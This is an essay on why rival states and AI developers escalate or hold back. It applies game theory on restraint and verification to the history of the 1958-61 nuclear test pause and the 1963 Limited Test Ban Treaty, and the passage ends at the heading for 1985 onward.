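# Escalation and restraint between rival developers of dangerous capabilities

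## Why rivals match each other's moves, and what could stop them

Rivals escalate when each answers the other's military or technical advances with its own. Restraint means holding back, alone or together with the rival. Research on both developed largely around nuclear weapons, and the same questions now face frontier developers, the companies and states that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the most capable level. Rivals who want to slow down often begin with a pause, or moratorium, a declared halt to an activity such as nuclear testing or AI training, with or without a treaty. A resumption is one party's restart of the work, whether or not the others agree.

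When one rival escalates, the others must decide how to respond. After the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, following a pause of almost three years, the United States could test too, wait to see what the Soviet tests achieved, or seek an agreement that would stop both. Matching a rival's move costs money and may set off another round. Waiting is cheaper, but only if responding later would still work. An agreement looks best in principle, but it depends on each side being able to tell whether the other is keeping it.

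### How states that want safety end up racing

Rivals can race even when neither wants to. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) traced this to the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to become safer makes other states less safe, so they arm in turn. The problem arises constantly between countries but rarely within them, where people can protect themselves without threatening their neighbors, for example by putting bars on their windows. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that strong could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended.

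Misreading a rival's intentions makes the problem worse. Leaders who think their own arms are plainly defensive tend to treat a rival's objection as proof of bad intent. Jervis cites a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty. Leaders can just as easily mistake an aggressor for an insecure state. British leaders in the 1930s were so worried about provoking an insecure Germany that they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

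Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two things. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If defence does, a state can restore its security with a smaller build-up than the one that alarmed it, its rival responds with a smaller one still, and the exchange dies down. If attack does, it is too dangerous for either side to wait for clear evidence of what the other is building. The second is whether defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones. If they can, a state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours, and preparations for an attack give some warning.

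A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, shows the logic of a race. It was about whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain if it alone built one, and would be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would be wasted. The memorandum therefore favoured building, but it left out the possibility that neither side would build.

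Game theorists call this structure the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate (here, to hold back) or to defect (to go ahead). The four possible payoffs to a player have standard letters:

- T, the temptation, for going ahead while the other holds back
- R, the reward, when both hold back
- P, the punishment, when both go ahead
- S, the sucker's payoff, for holding back while the other goes ahead

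The order is T > R > P > S. Each player does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, so in a single round both go ahead and get P, although both would prefer R. Jervis contrasts this with the stag hunt, a game in which joint restraint is everyone's first choice and fails only because players fear that others will defect. Reassurance may be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma even a fully reassured player does better by cheating.

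Jervis thought the strongest force behind the dilemma was the fear of ending up with S, the outcome of holding back while the rival goes ahead. A state that can survive being cheated can let the other move first and then respond. Much of the disagreement over whether to match a rival is therefore about how bad S would be. American opponents of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb believed the country would keep its margin of safety even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while advocates expected catastrophe.

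### When the threat of retaliation is enough

Real rivals face each other repeatedly, which changes the payoffs they must weigh. Suppose both sides are holding back, and each will go ahead permanently once it discovers that the other has cheated. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. It is close to 1 for a patient player and lower for a government that expects to lose office soon or a company that expects the race to end soon. Let k be the detection delay, the number of periods between a violation and its discovery.

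A player who holds back for ever collects R in every period, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

A player who cheats collects T for k periods and P from then on, which is worth

T(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) + δ^k P/(1 − δ)

Restraint pays at least as well as cheating when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δ^k(T − P), and rearranging gives

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

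The numerator is what a cheat gains in each period before discovery, and the denominator is how far the cheat's payoff falls afterwards. If T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5, so a δ of 0.5 is enough when the delay is one period. When the delay is four periods, δ must be at least the fourth root of 0.5, about 0.84. A player whose δ is 0.9 will stay honest if the delay is six periods or fewer and will cheat if it is seven or more.

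The condition doesn't include S because it covers only the incentives of the state that might cheat. The victim receives S throughout the delay. A state unsure of its rival's payoffs or patience may refuse a pause because of that risk alone, even if the rival would have kept to it. The calculation also assumes that nobody raises a false alarm and that the injured state will retaliate for ever, at a cost to itself.

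The more serious weakness is the payoff after discovery. The sums above assume that retaliation drags the cheat down to P. If cheating has meanwhile produced a lasting lead, the cheat gets some larger amount, L, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − L). Using the same numbers:

| Cheat's payoff after discovery | Required δ, delay of one period | Required δ, delay of four periods |
|---|---|---|
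| 1 (full retaliation) | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 2 (partial lead) | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 3 or more (lead worth at least as much as joint restraint) | none is enough | none is enough |

In the last row, the cheat gets 5 before discovery and at least 3 after it, while honesty yields a steady 3, so even a very patient developer does better by cheating. This is the danger of breakout, a fast move from compliance to a capability that the rival cannot match in time. Models of AI races often assume a prize of this kind. Restraint then depends on whether the other side can discover the cheating and respond before the cheat secures the lead.

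### The rival abroad and the lobby at home

All of this treats each side as responding to the other. The view that arms races work this way is called action and reaction, and its best-known statement comes from a speech by Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense, in September 1967. In the speech, recorded in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), McNamara spoke of a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon". He argued that if the United States built a heavy defence against ballistic missiles, the Soviet Union would have a strong motive to add enough offensive weapons to cancel it out.

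Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) points out that McNamara, oddly, used the same speech that contained his classic statement of action and reaction to endorse a limited missile defence, ostensibly against China. For an explanation, it refers readers to a 1972 essay by Morton Halperin on the bureaucratic and domestic politics behind that decision. The decision owed a good deal to pressure at home, which comes from armed services, manufacturers, legislators and voters who want a weapon for reasons of their own.

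Jervis argues that nuclear weapons should have made matching less urgent, because a state that can retaliate after any attack has no purely military reason to answer every addition to its rival's forces. His analysis allows for the possibility that states that matched anyway feared looking irresolute, or that domestic groups wanted the weapons. He notes that cooperation becomes especially hard when a military-industrial complex values arms for their own sake.

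In the repeated game, domestic benefits from going ahead make restraint harder to sustain. Suppose going ahead brings a developer an extra benefit of 1 in each period, whatever its rival does. The payoff from going ahead alone (T) rises to 6 and the payoff when both race (P) rises to 2, while the payoff from joint restraint (R) stays at 3. The fraction (T − R)/(T − P) rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the δ required with a four-period delay rises from 0.84 to 0.93. With a domestic benefit of 2, racing is worth as much as joint restraint, so the threat of a race deters neither side and no δ is high enough to sustain restraint.

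Hawkish writers attack the idea of action and reaction on other grounds. In a study, the American National Institute for Public Policy (2021) disputes the inference that other nuclear powers would hold back if the United States did. In proceedings from later that year, the institute went further, claiming that since the 1960s American programmes had reacted to opponents' arming and never caused it. It also cited senior Russians who saw no need to respond to Britain's apparent decision to enlarge its arsenal. The British example is decent evidence that some moves go unanswered. The broader claim is harder to accept as a refutation, since a United States that reacts to the Soviet Union is still reacting. The institute is really denying that opponents also react to the United States.

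When one side pauses, it comes close to testing why rivals develop dangerous capabilities. The other side should slow down if the rivals were mainly responding to each other, but if they were building mainly for domestic reasons, it will carry on or stop only when its own politics allow.

### Osgood's arms race in reverse

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, accepted that rivals match each other's escalations and thought they could match each other's restraint too. In October 1961, weeks after the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, he told a student meeting at Harvard that each belligerent step provoked another, and that the speed of these responses was a reason for hope. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), the steps under discussion were peripheral, such as withdrawing from some foreign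 bases or making the American early-warning system work in both directions.

Osgood's 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, turned this into a method called GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. The Clinton St. Quarterly, a magazine from the American Northwest, reproduced its six rules in 1987. One side begins with steps of its own and takes greater risks only as the opponent reciprocates. It varies the field and location of its steps, perhaps following a military gesture with one in science or trade, and keeps the opponent from predicting the next one. It acts sincerely, since a sham would soon be exposed. It announces each step in advance as part of a deliberate policy and openly invites a response. It keeps taking steps for a considerable time even if the opponent doesn't respond at once.

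The last rule separates GRIT from tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the rival's previous move. Once two tit-for-tat players are both defecting, they keep defecting because each copies the other. Osgood started from mutual defection. A GRIT player keeps offering steps through a run of refusals, but makes them small so that the sucker's payoff stays close to what the player was already getting. Jervis makes a related point that breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones means either side loses little if the other defects and would gain little by defecting.

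GRIT also differs from a treaty in that the two sides need not agree on a text or act at the same time, and either can stop when it likes. Osgood called the process "more like courtship than marriage". Arms-control specialists now speak of reciprocal unilateral measures, steps of restraint that each side announces on its own, expecting the other to respond in kind. Their advantage is speed, but the two sides may never have agreed on what counts as a violation, and a new government has no legal duty to continue them.

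Supporters usually cite the events of 1963. In June, President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. According to the Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production five days later, and within ten days of the speech negotiators had agreed on a hotline between the two capitals. By autumn the exchange was stalling. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, whose account the magazine follows, attributed this partly to Soviet success with the same approach. Moscow began offering its own initiatives, which Washington had to answer or else harm the improved mood, while West Germany and other allies objected.

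This is suggestive, but it is a weak test of Osgood's theory. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he had not heard of GRIT until long afterwards and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Both governments also had reason enough to want calm because they had just been through the Cuban missile crisis.

In 1965 the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz raised other doubts in *Unilateral Initiatives*. He granted that such steps had helped bring about real agreements but thought their advocates overestimated how reasonably officials would act under stress. He also noted that workers in arms factories depended on the Cold War for their jobs and might fear disarmament more than the arms race. If he was right, a generous first step could fail at home before the rival had time to respond.

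### Checking a promise, and what the inspector sees

Rivals can begin small steps on trust, but larger steps need verification, meaning any way for one party to check that another is keeping a commitment. A state can do some of this alone through national technical means, its own instruments for watching another state from outside, such as satellites and seismometers. It needs the other state's help for on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors check the place where the limited activity could occur. Better verification shortens the detection delay, and by the arithmetic above, a short enough delay should make restraint possible even between quite impatient rivals. The puzzle is why states usually refuse to let inspectors in, when doing so could usually shorten the delay.

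The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, locate the trouble in the inspection itself. In their model one state, B, may arm in secret while another, A, watches. An attempt to arm succeeds in any one period with probability λ (lambda), and success is obvious to all. If the attempt fails, A still detects it with probability τ (tau), which is higher when B opens up to monitoring. A rewards B's compliance with a better settlement of whatever the two are disputing, and withdraws the reward on catching B. B has no reason to cheat in secret if

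δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]G ≥ δλ(W − V) − c

G is the total value a deal saves the two sides, W is what B could get from conflict once newly armed, V is what B gets under punishment, and c is the cost of the attempt. (Coe and Vaynman write S for G and k for c.) The left side is the most B can expect to lose through exposure, and the right side is B's net gain from trying. Raising τ raises the left side. Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring had no other effect, some imperfect level of monitoring would always support a deal, however great the temptation.

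That holds even where B could arm fast and A could respond only slowly, because A can reward B for staying honest. The last row of the table is more pessimistic because the bare prisoner's dilemma allows no such reward.

But an inspector who visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned missile also learns how well the base is guarded and what else it contains. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter B from cheating, but not so much that A would rather attack, or arm using what it has learned, than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both requirements.

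Whether inspections expose a country's defences depends on what the deal limits. Plants that make fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, are few, large and slow, so inspectors can watch them without touring the country's defences. Turning that material into a weapon is a small job that could be done at many military bases, so checking a ban on it would mean inspecting those bases.

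Coe and Vaynman support the argument with three groups of cases. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until the 2003 invasion. The security office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was covertly helping people who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had already penetrated earlier inspection teams. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved the palaces, the security office or similar places.

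Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in plain view, but signed no comparable limits on armies or air forces. Checking such limits would have required inspectors, and Britain did not want anyone to see how low its stocks of war material had fallen, a shortage the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

By contrast, the Cold War talks failed at first and succeeded later. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded after satellites had improved each side's ability to monitor the other on its own. In the early 1980s the two sides could not agree on inspections for a ban on intermediate-range missiles. They signed a ban in 1987, after American negotiators had replaced "anytime anywhere" inspections with a narrower scheme. The scheme included a sensor at a factory gate that could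 recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

The cases fit well, perhaps too well. Coe and Vaynman rely largely on what officials said to judge how severe the trade-off was, and an official who dislikes a deal for other reasons has a motive to cite security. In their own account of the 1987 treaty, for example, part of the change was technical, but Soviet leaders also concluded that their generals had been protecting their own incompetence more than any military secret. That looks like domestic politics, which the article otherwise treats as secondary. There is also less evidence about internal Soviet debates than about American ones.

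The three settings in which the trade-off appeared account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, though much of that spending might have gone ahead without it. The main model lets only one side arm, but Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results survive when both sides can. The model also rules out false alarms, which is a more important simplification, and they accept that deals get harder to sustain as false alarms become more common.

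Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, agrees that proving compliance without inviting espionage is a real problem, but first asks why adversaries negotiate at all. A state that expects to win the race may not want to negotiate, however good the inspectors are.

Coe and Vaynman suggest, but do not test, some ways to ease the trade-off for rivals who want a deal. Better sensors could let each side see more from outside. Open societies should be easier to watch, so two of them should find it easier to agree. A third party could inspect a state and report only whether it was complying, if both sides trusted the inspectors to report honestly and keep everything else secret. United Nations inspectors had this role in Iraq, but the United States reportedly used them to spy.

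## The nuclear test pause of 1958 to 1961 and how the United States answered its end

The first long pause in nuclear testing began without inspectors or a treaty. From 1953 to 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 atmospheric tests, according to the National Security Archive (2003), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. In 1954 fallout from an American test reached a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to the death of one crew member, and opposition to testing grew around the world. President Eisenhower privately liked the idea of a moratorium, partly because it would put Moscow in a difficult position. But he was reluctant to overrule the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the weapons and wanted to keep testing so that the United States would stay ahead.

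At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union put pressure on the United States and Britain by announcing that it had stopped testing on its own. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, persuaded Khrushchev to sponsor a conference of scientists in Geneva on how to detect violations. The scientists concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two countries did the same. Talks on a permanent ban were due to open on 31 October, and all three countries rushed to finish tests in the weeks before. The United States held its last test on 30 October, and the Soviet Union continued until 3 November.

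The pause rested only on the three governments' own announcements, which grew weaker over time. In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. On 29 December Eisenhower declared that the United States would be free to test again from the new year but would give notice first. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960. Because France was an American ally, the Soviet Union could complain that the West was testing while the Soviets held back, and in May 1961 it threatened to resume if the French continued. The Soviet Union resumed even though France held no further tests that summer, which suggests that French testing was more an excuse than a cause.

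### The argument over inspections

Other countries can detect a nuclear test in the air by collecting its radioactive debris, but an underground test may produce only a tremor that resembles a small earthquake. The Geneva talks stalled over what to do about such tremors. The United States wanted to send inspectors to investigate them, while the Soviet Union wanted a veto over each visit and wanted the host country to supply most of the staff at the control posts. The Soviet Union dropped its demand for a veto for a time, but by then new American data had suggested that the Geneva scientists were too optimistic about telling tests from earthquakes. The data turned out to be misleading, but in the meantime they led the United States to harden its demands, and opponents of the pause worked out elaborate ways to hide a test.

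In the spring of 1960 the two sides agreed on the outline of a treaty that would ban all nuclear tests except small underground ones, which a further moratorium would cover. Their leaders still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium, perhaps at a summit in Paris that May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, which ended the chance of a deal in Paris.

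In the early 1960s American officials usually asked for 20 inspections a year, enough to visit a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory. That implies about 100 such tremors a year. The usual Soviet figure was three. Suppose inspectors pick q of the 100 tremors at random and recognise any test they visit. A country that hides n tests among the tremors then escapes with a probability of about (1 − q/100)^n, and the chance of catching it at least once is roughly as follows:

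| Inspections a year | One secret test | Five secret tests | Ten secret tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 26% |
| 8 | 8% | 34% | 57% |
| 20 | 20% | 67% | 89% |

Even a modest quota of inspections would have made a long programme of secret tests risky, though a single test would usually have gone undetected. The odds of detection would have depended on how well the inspectors chose their sites and how well the violator hid the evidence. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, was willing to accept an imperfect system because it would still discourage cheating. Conservative Republicans in the Senate, which would have to approve any treaty, wanted an ironclad one.

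By the end of 1962 the two sides were close on the number of inspections. American officials thought eight to ten would be enough, Kennedy was prepared to consider six or even five, and Khrushchev had offered two or three. The disagreement was partly due to a misunderstanding. Khrushchev thought he was accepting an American offer of two to four inspections, made in conversation by the negotiator Arthur Dean, but Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. No interpreter had been present, according to the *Summary of Print Volume VII* of *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's published record of its diplomacy.

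Khrushchev also had a reason to dislike inspections, however few. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Eisenhower had valued inspection as a way to open Soviet society to outside observers. Coe and Vaynman describe a trade-off in which inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying, and this explains the dispute over the number of inspections better than seismology does. Three inspections would catch cheating almost as well as five, but a government that fears what inspectors will see has little reason to compromise on the number.

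### Two governments preparing to test

Khrushchev decided to resume nuclear testing weeks before he announced it publicly. Andrei Sakharov, a leading Soviet weapons physicist, later recalled that Khrushchev told scientists at a meeting on 10 July 1961 that tests would resume in the autumn. Sakharov objected that this would damage the test-ban talks, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others. That summer Khrushchev also told John McCloy, Kennedy's adviser on disarmament, that his military was pressing him. He described 100-megaton bombs, each with the force of 100 million tons of TNT, as an economical way to use his large rockets.

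The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, blaming the crisis over Berlin, and carried out the first test on 1 September. One American count lists 45 explosions in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton. A 1996 Russian government catalogue lists 59 for the year. The largest, on 30 October, was the most powerful bomb ever exploded. The same American count puts it at 63 megatons, while the usual Russian figure is 50. A series on this scale takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union had been preparing to test while its negotiators in Geneva discussed a ban.

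Semyon Tsarapkin, a Soviet negotiator, later gave a plainer reason than Berlin for resuming tests. He said the United States was ahead and the Soviet Union could not let it keep the advantage. A panel of American experts under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky had reached a similar view before the tests resumed. It told Kennedy in July that the United States would keep some of its lead for a while if neither side tested (*Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*, in *Foreign Relations of the United States*). It also thought that the state of Soviet weapons gave Moscow a strong incentive to resume. Because the pause had preserved an American lead, it was worth less to the Soviet Union.

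The panel's main job was to advise on whether the United States should test. It could not tell whether the Soviet Union had been cheating, since small underground explosions could have escaped notice. If the Soviet Union alone tested in secret and on a large scale, it might take the lead in as little as three or four years. But a reasonable delay would not be critical for any of the proposed American tests. The panel concluded that Kennedy could decide whether to test in the near term mainly on other grounds.

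Kennedy had already sketched a plan by then. Bundy's *Memorandum by the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1961) recorded on 28 July that Dean would return to Geneva for "one last try". If it failed, the president would announce that Soviet folly had made a treaty impossible. He might then authorise quiet preparations for tests, to begin no earlier than 1962. On 8 August, Kennedy told the National Security Council that the country should clearly resume testing "fairly soon" (*Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council*, Foreign Relations of the United States).

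Bundy's *Memorandum from Bundy to President Kennedy, August 8* (1961), a briefing paper for the same meeting, reports that nobody saw much net advantage in testing before the end of 1961. Bundy also passed on a warning from Eisenhower's former science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, who believed the Russians hoped the Americans would test first and open the way for Soviet tests.

So in July both governments were moving towards resuming tests. The United States would probably have tested in 1962 or soon after even if the Soviet Union had held off, although Kennedy had left himself room to wait and might have done so. The Soviet series certainly changed the timing, and it caught the Americans unready. They had dismantled most of their test facilities in Nevada and the Pacific after 1958. On the day of the Soviet announcement, Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned in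 *Letter from Seaborg to Bundy, August 30* (1961) that few underground sites were available and that a properly coordinated programme would take four or five weeks to start.

### Sixteen days to the first American test

Kennedy recalled Dean from Geneva the same evening. The next day he called the Soviet announcement "atomic blackmail" and said he was entirely confident that the American stockpile was "wholly adequate" for the country's defence (Kennedy, 1961, *White House Statement Following the President's Meeting With the National Security Council*).

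President Kennedy's advisers disagreed about how to use the Soviet decision to resume testing. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that the decision was "a bonanza". Stevenson (1961), in *Memorandum by the Ambassador to the United Nations*, proposed taking the matter to the Security Council, then to the General Assembly, and announcing American tests only after the Soviet Union had rejected a final appeal, probably in the middle of October. If the Soviet Union accepted a UN call to stop, the United States would have to stop too.

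McCloy argued against delay in *Memorandum From the President's Special Adviser on Disarmament*. The United States would resume testing sooner or later, he wrote, and this would do the least harm while the world was still blaming Moscow. He thought a debate at the United Nations would end in demands for a pause without controls, which Washington could not accept.

Kennedy at first came closer to what Stevenson wanted. On 3 September he and Macmillan offered Khrushchev an immediate ban on atmospheric tests. *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan Proposing a Three-Power Agreement* (Kennedy, 1961) asked for no new controls, because the two governments believed their existing instruments could detect such tests. The offer avoided the inspection dispute by leaving out underground tests. It was open until 9 September.

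Kennedy ordered underground tests on the afternoon of 5 September, before the deadline for a Soviet reply to the offer to ban atmospheric tests. Earlier that day, after a third Soviet explosion, Bundy had telephoned Rusk to say that the president's patience was at an end. Rusk suggested holding the announcement until the next morning, when the leaders of non-aligned countries meeting in Belgrade would have left, and thought that an actual explosion should come only when it made sense for testing. Bundy replied that Kennedy felt "his flank needs to be guarded", according to the *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1961) in Foreign Relations of the United States. Khrushchev formally rejected the offer on 9 September.

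The same day, Kennedy (1961) told Macmillan in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* that the decision had become inevitable once the Soviet Union resumed testing, and that "the gravest of our dangers is that we may seem less determined than Khrushchev". Around this time McNamara asked the Atomic Energy Commission whether it could supply three shots at intervals of two, four and six weeks. Officials also asked how soon the commission could fire one strong enough for people outside the test site to feel, since the world might not notice small explosions unless the government announced them.

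The first test took place in Nevada on 15 September and opened a series called Operation Nougat. The White House said that, unlike the Soviet tests, it had produced no fallout. This was not quite true, because some gas had vented through fissures in the ground, as Wiesner noted a few weeks later in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*.

It's hard to find a military reason for such haste. Kennedy had just called the stockpile adequate, and his scientists had told him that the tests could wait. Even the Defense Department, which wanted underground testing to resume, had conceded in August that a few more months of delay were unlikely to matter much. The surviving messages from that week are about the risk of looking weak to allies and at home.

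### Whether to test in the atmosphere

Testing in the atmosphere was a harder decision, because it would spread fallout and lose the United States its advantage in world opinion. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, recommended it on 29 September. When Kennedy's senior advisers met in October, they had evidence on 24 Soviet tests. Preliminary analysis showed nothing beyond American capabilities, according to Foreign Relations of the United States' *Memorandum of Conversation*. McNamara said the breadth of the Soviet programme had surprised him. Rusk asked whether the United States would still have the advantage if all atmospheric testing stopped that day, and McNamara said it would.

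McNamara still wanted to prepare. He worried that if the Soviet Union ran another such series in 12 to 18 months, the United States would be in serious trouble. Paul Nitze, one of his senior officials, thought some tests would be a good idea if the Berlin talks failed. Bundy objected that this was a different matter, and that tests for political effect would not help the American position. Kennedy made the same distinction publicly in early November, when he promised not to test in the atmosphere for psychological or political reasons. A few days later the UN General Assembly called for a moratorium by 71 votes to 20, with the Soviet Union and the Western nuclear powers voting against.

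The proposed tests were of three kinds. Some would confirm that finished weapons worked. Others would develop lighter warheads, leaving room on a missile for decoys that might confuse a defence. The rest would measure the effects of high-altitude explosions, which might disable an incoming missile or blind the radar used to defend against it. The military case was strongest for these high-altitude tests, because American officials feared that the Soviet Union was learning how to shoot missiles down. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, still saw no critical need for any of the tests that autumn, and pointed out that most of the useful ones could not be ready for some time.

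On 1 December Kennedy approved preparations for 27 tests but reserved the decision to carry them out. In January 1962 Bundy's deputy, Carl Kaysen, made a careful case against carrying them out. In *Memorandum From the President's Deputy Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, he proposed a four-year treaty banning atmospheric tests and asked what would happen if the Soviet Union signed in bad faith, prepared in secret and began a large series after two or three years.

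Kaysen answered that the United States would have time to respond, because the margin of deterrence could not disappear "in six months or a year, much less overnight". The United States could keep ships, an island base and laboratory teams ready for about $30 million at the start and $15 million a year, and could begin its own tests 60 to 90 days after the Soviet ones. Recovering full efficiency might take a year. But the Soviet Union would need around five years to get from a revealing test to a large working missile defence, and much of that work would be visible from outside. The United States could also add missiles more cheaply than the Soviet Union could add defences.

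In repeated-game terms, the sucker's payoff under an atmospheric test ban was tolerable, because the victim could detect cheating easily and almost immediately, and respond long before the cheat had a usable lead. Kaysen still thought the Soviet Union would probably refuse the ban, since it had little experience of testing underground and would be set back.

The opposing argument was that readiness to test would not last. A White House paper from early 1962, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States (1962), quoted the British weapons scientist William Penney as saying that good scientists in an open society would not stay focused on problems they could work on only if somebody else broke an agreement. On this view, the government also could not keep thousands of people ready without a test date. The Soviet Union would then be free to prepare another surprise, which would damage public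 confidence and strengthen the American far right.

Recent experience supported the first part of this, because American testing capacity had decayed badly after 1958. But the United States had dismantled its facilities then, whereas Kaysen proposed paying to maintain them, so the experience was not a fair test of his proposal. The White House paper also seems written to persuade doubters such as Stevenson and the leader of the British opposition, and its reasons may not match Kennedy's own. It is more informative where it concedes that there was "no immediate danger" and that no single test could justify resuming.

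In February, Rusk supported testing in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Kennedy*. He thought the best argument against it was that American tests would make further Soviet tests more certain. He set this argument aside because he expected the Soviet Union to test again whatever the United States did. Kaysen had predicted that the spring series would certainly provoke a Soviet response. The Soviet Union conducted a second large series in 1962, but this was consistent with both forecasts and so could not show who was right.

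Macmillan did not think the Americans had to respond with tests of their own, but Kennedy needed Britain's Christmas Island in the Pacific as a test site. Macmillan agreed on condition that any announcement came with a new disarmament initiative. Kennedy announced the preparations on 2 March and approved the series on 18 April. The series, Operation Dominic, began a week later and ran until early November. The official American list has 36 explosions, more than the 27 in the December plan.

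Military need therefore mattered more in the spring of 1962 than it had in September, though mainly as insurance against the next Soviet series. Political pressure also shaped the choice. Officials worried about how another surprise would look, and the White House paper argued that generals who lacked confidence in their missiles would ask for twice as many of everything.

### A treaty that needed no inspectors

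On 27 August 1962, while both sides were still testing, Kennedy and Macmillan offered Khrushchev either a complete ban with inspections or a partial one, without inspections, covering the atmosphere, outer space and the seas. Khrushchev wanted to combine the partial ban with a moratorium on underground tests, according to his letter to Kennedy quoted in Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962* (1962). After 1961, the United States would not accept another moratorium that nobody could check.

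The Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 made both Kennedy and Khrushchev more eager for a test ban agreement, but the argument over inspections continued into the spring. In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, Kennedy promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. He also announced that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would hold high-level talks in Moscow, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big 3 OK A-Ban Talks In Moscow; U.S. Sets Moratorium on Tests* (1963) reported. Khrushchev called the speech the best by an American president since Roosevelt.

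The Moscow talks opened on 15 July. Khrushchev immediately withdrew his offer of two or three inspections, which ended any hope of a complete ban, and the negotiators turned to the partial draft from the previous August. The United States gave up a clause allowing peaceful explosions in return for a clause allowing countries to withdraw. The Soviet side dropped its demand for a non-aggression pact alongside the treaty. The negotiators initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July, and it was in force by October.

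In a 1967 article, *The Kennedy Experiment*, Etzioni treated the months from the speech to Kennedy's death in November as a partial test of the idea, close to Osgood's, that gestures by one side can prompt gestures by the other. He cited the halt in Soviet bomber production and smaller exchanges in which the Soviet Union stopped opposing UN observers in Yemen and the United States stopped opposing full status for Hungary's UN delegation. He thought these steps first improved the atmosphere, and formal agreements followed.

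The order of events only partly supports this. Khrushchev had agreed to the Moscow talks before Kennedy announced the testing halt, after months of secret correspondence, so the halt cannot have persuaded him to negotiate. The draft treaty was already almost a year old. Kennedy gave up little by halting tests, because Dominic had ended seven months earlier, and Etzioni himself described the early American moves as psychological gestures more than disarmament.

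Both governments also had other motives. Kennedy feared a world of 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s and wanted to put pressure on China. The Soviet Union worried about a West German bomb and was quarrelling openly with Beijing. The speech may have made it easier for Khrushchev to accept the partial ban without the underground moratorium he had asked for in September, which would be a narrower effect than the word "experiment" suggests.

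The Limited Test Ban Treaty ended American, Soviet and British testing in the atmosphere, and with it most of the fallout. France and China refused to sign and kept testing above ground for years. The treaty left underground testing legal, which let each of the three signatories monitor the others with its own instruments instead of admitting inspectors. The Joint Chiefs made their support conditional on the White House's terms for further testing and on better national monitoring, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. In August 1963, the month of the signing, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing a series of larger underground tests. Such tests became routine for both superpowers, and there was no treaty text banning all nuclear tests until 1996.

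## Nuclear test pauses from 1985 to 2026

After the 1963 treaty, the superpowers tested underground for more than twenty years before either tried stopping again. Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, began a pause on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. When the Soviet Union paused again in 1991, the United States joined within a year and has not exploded a nuclear device since.

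### A pause that Washington refused to join

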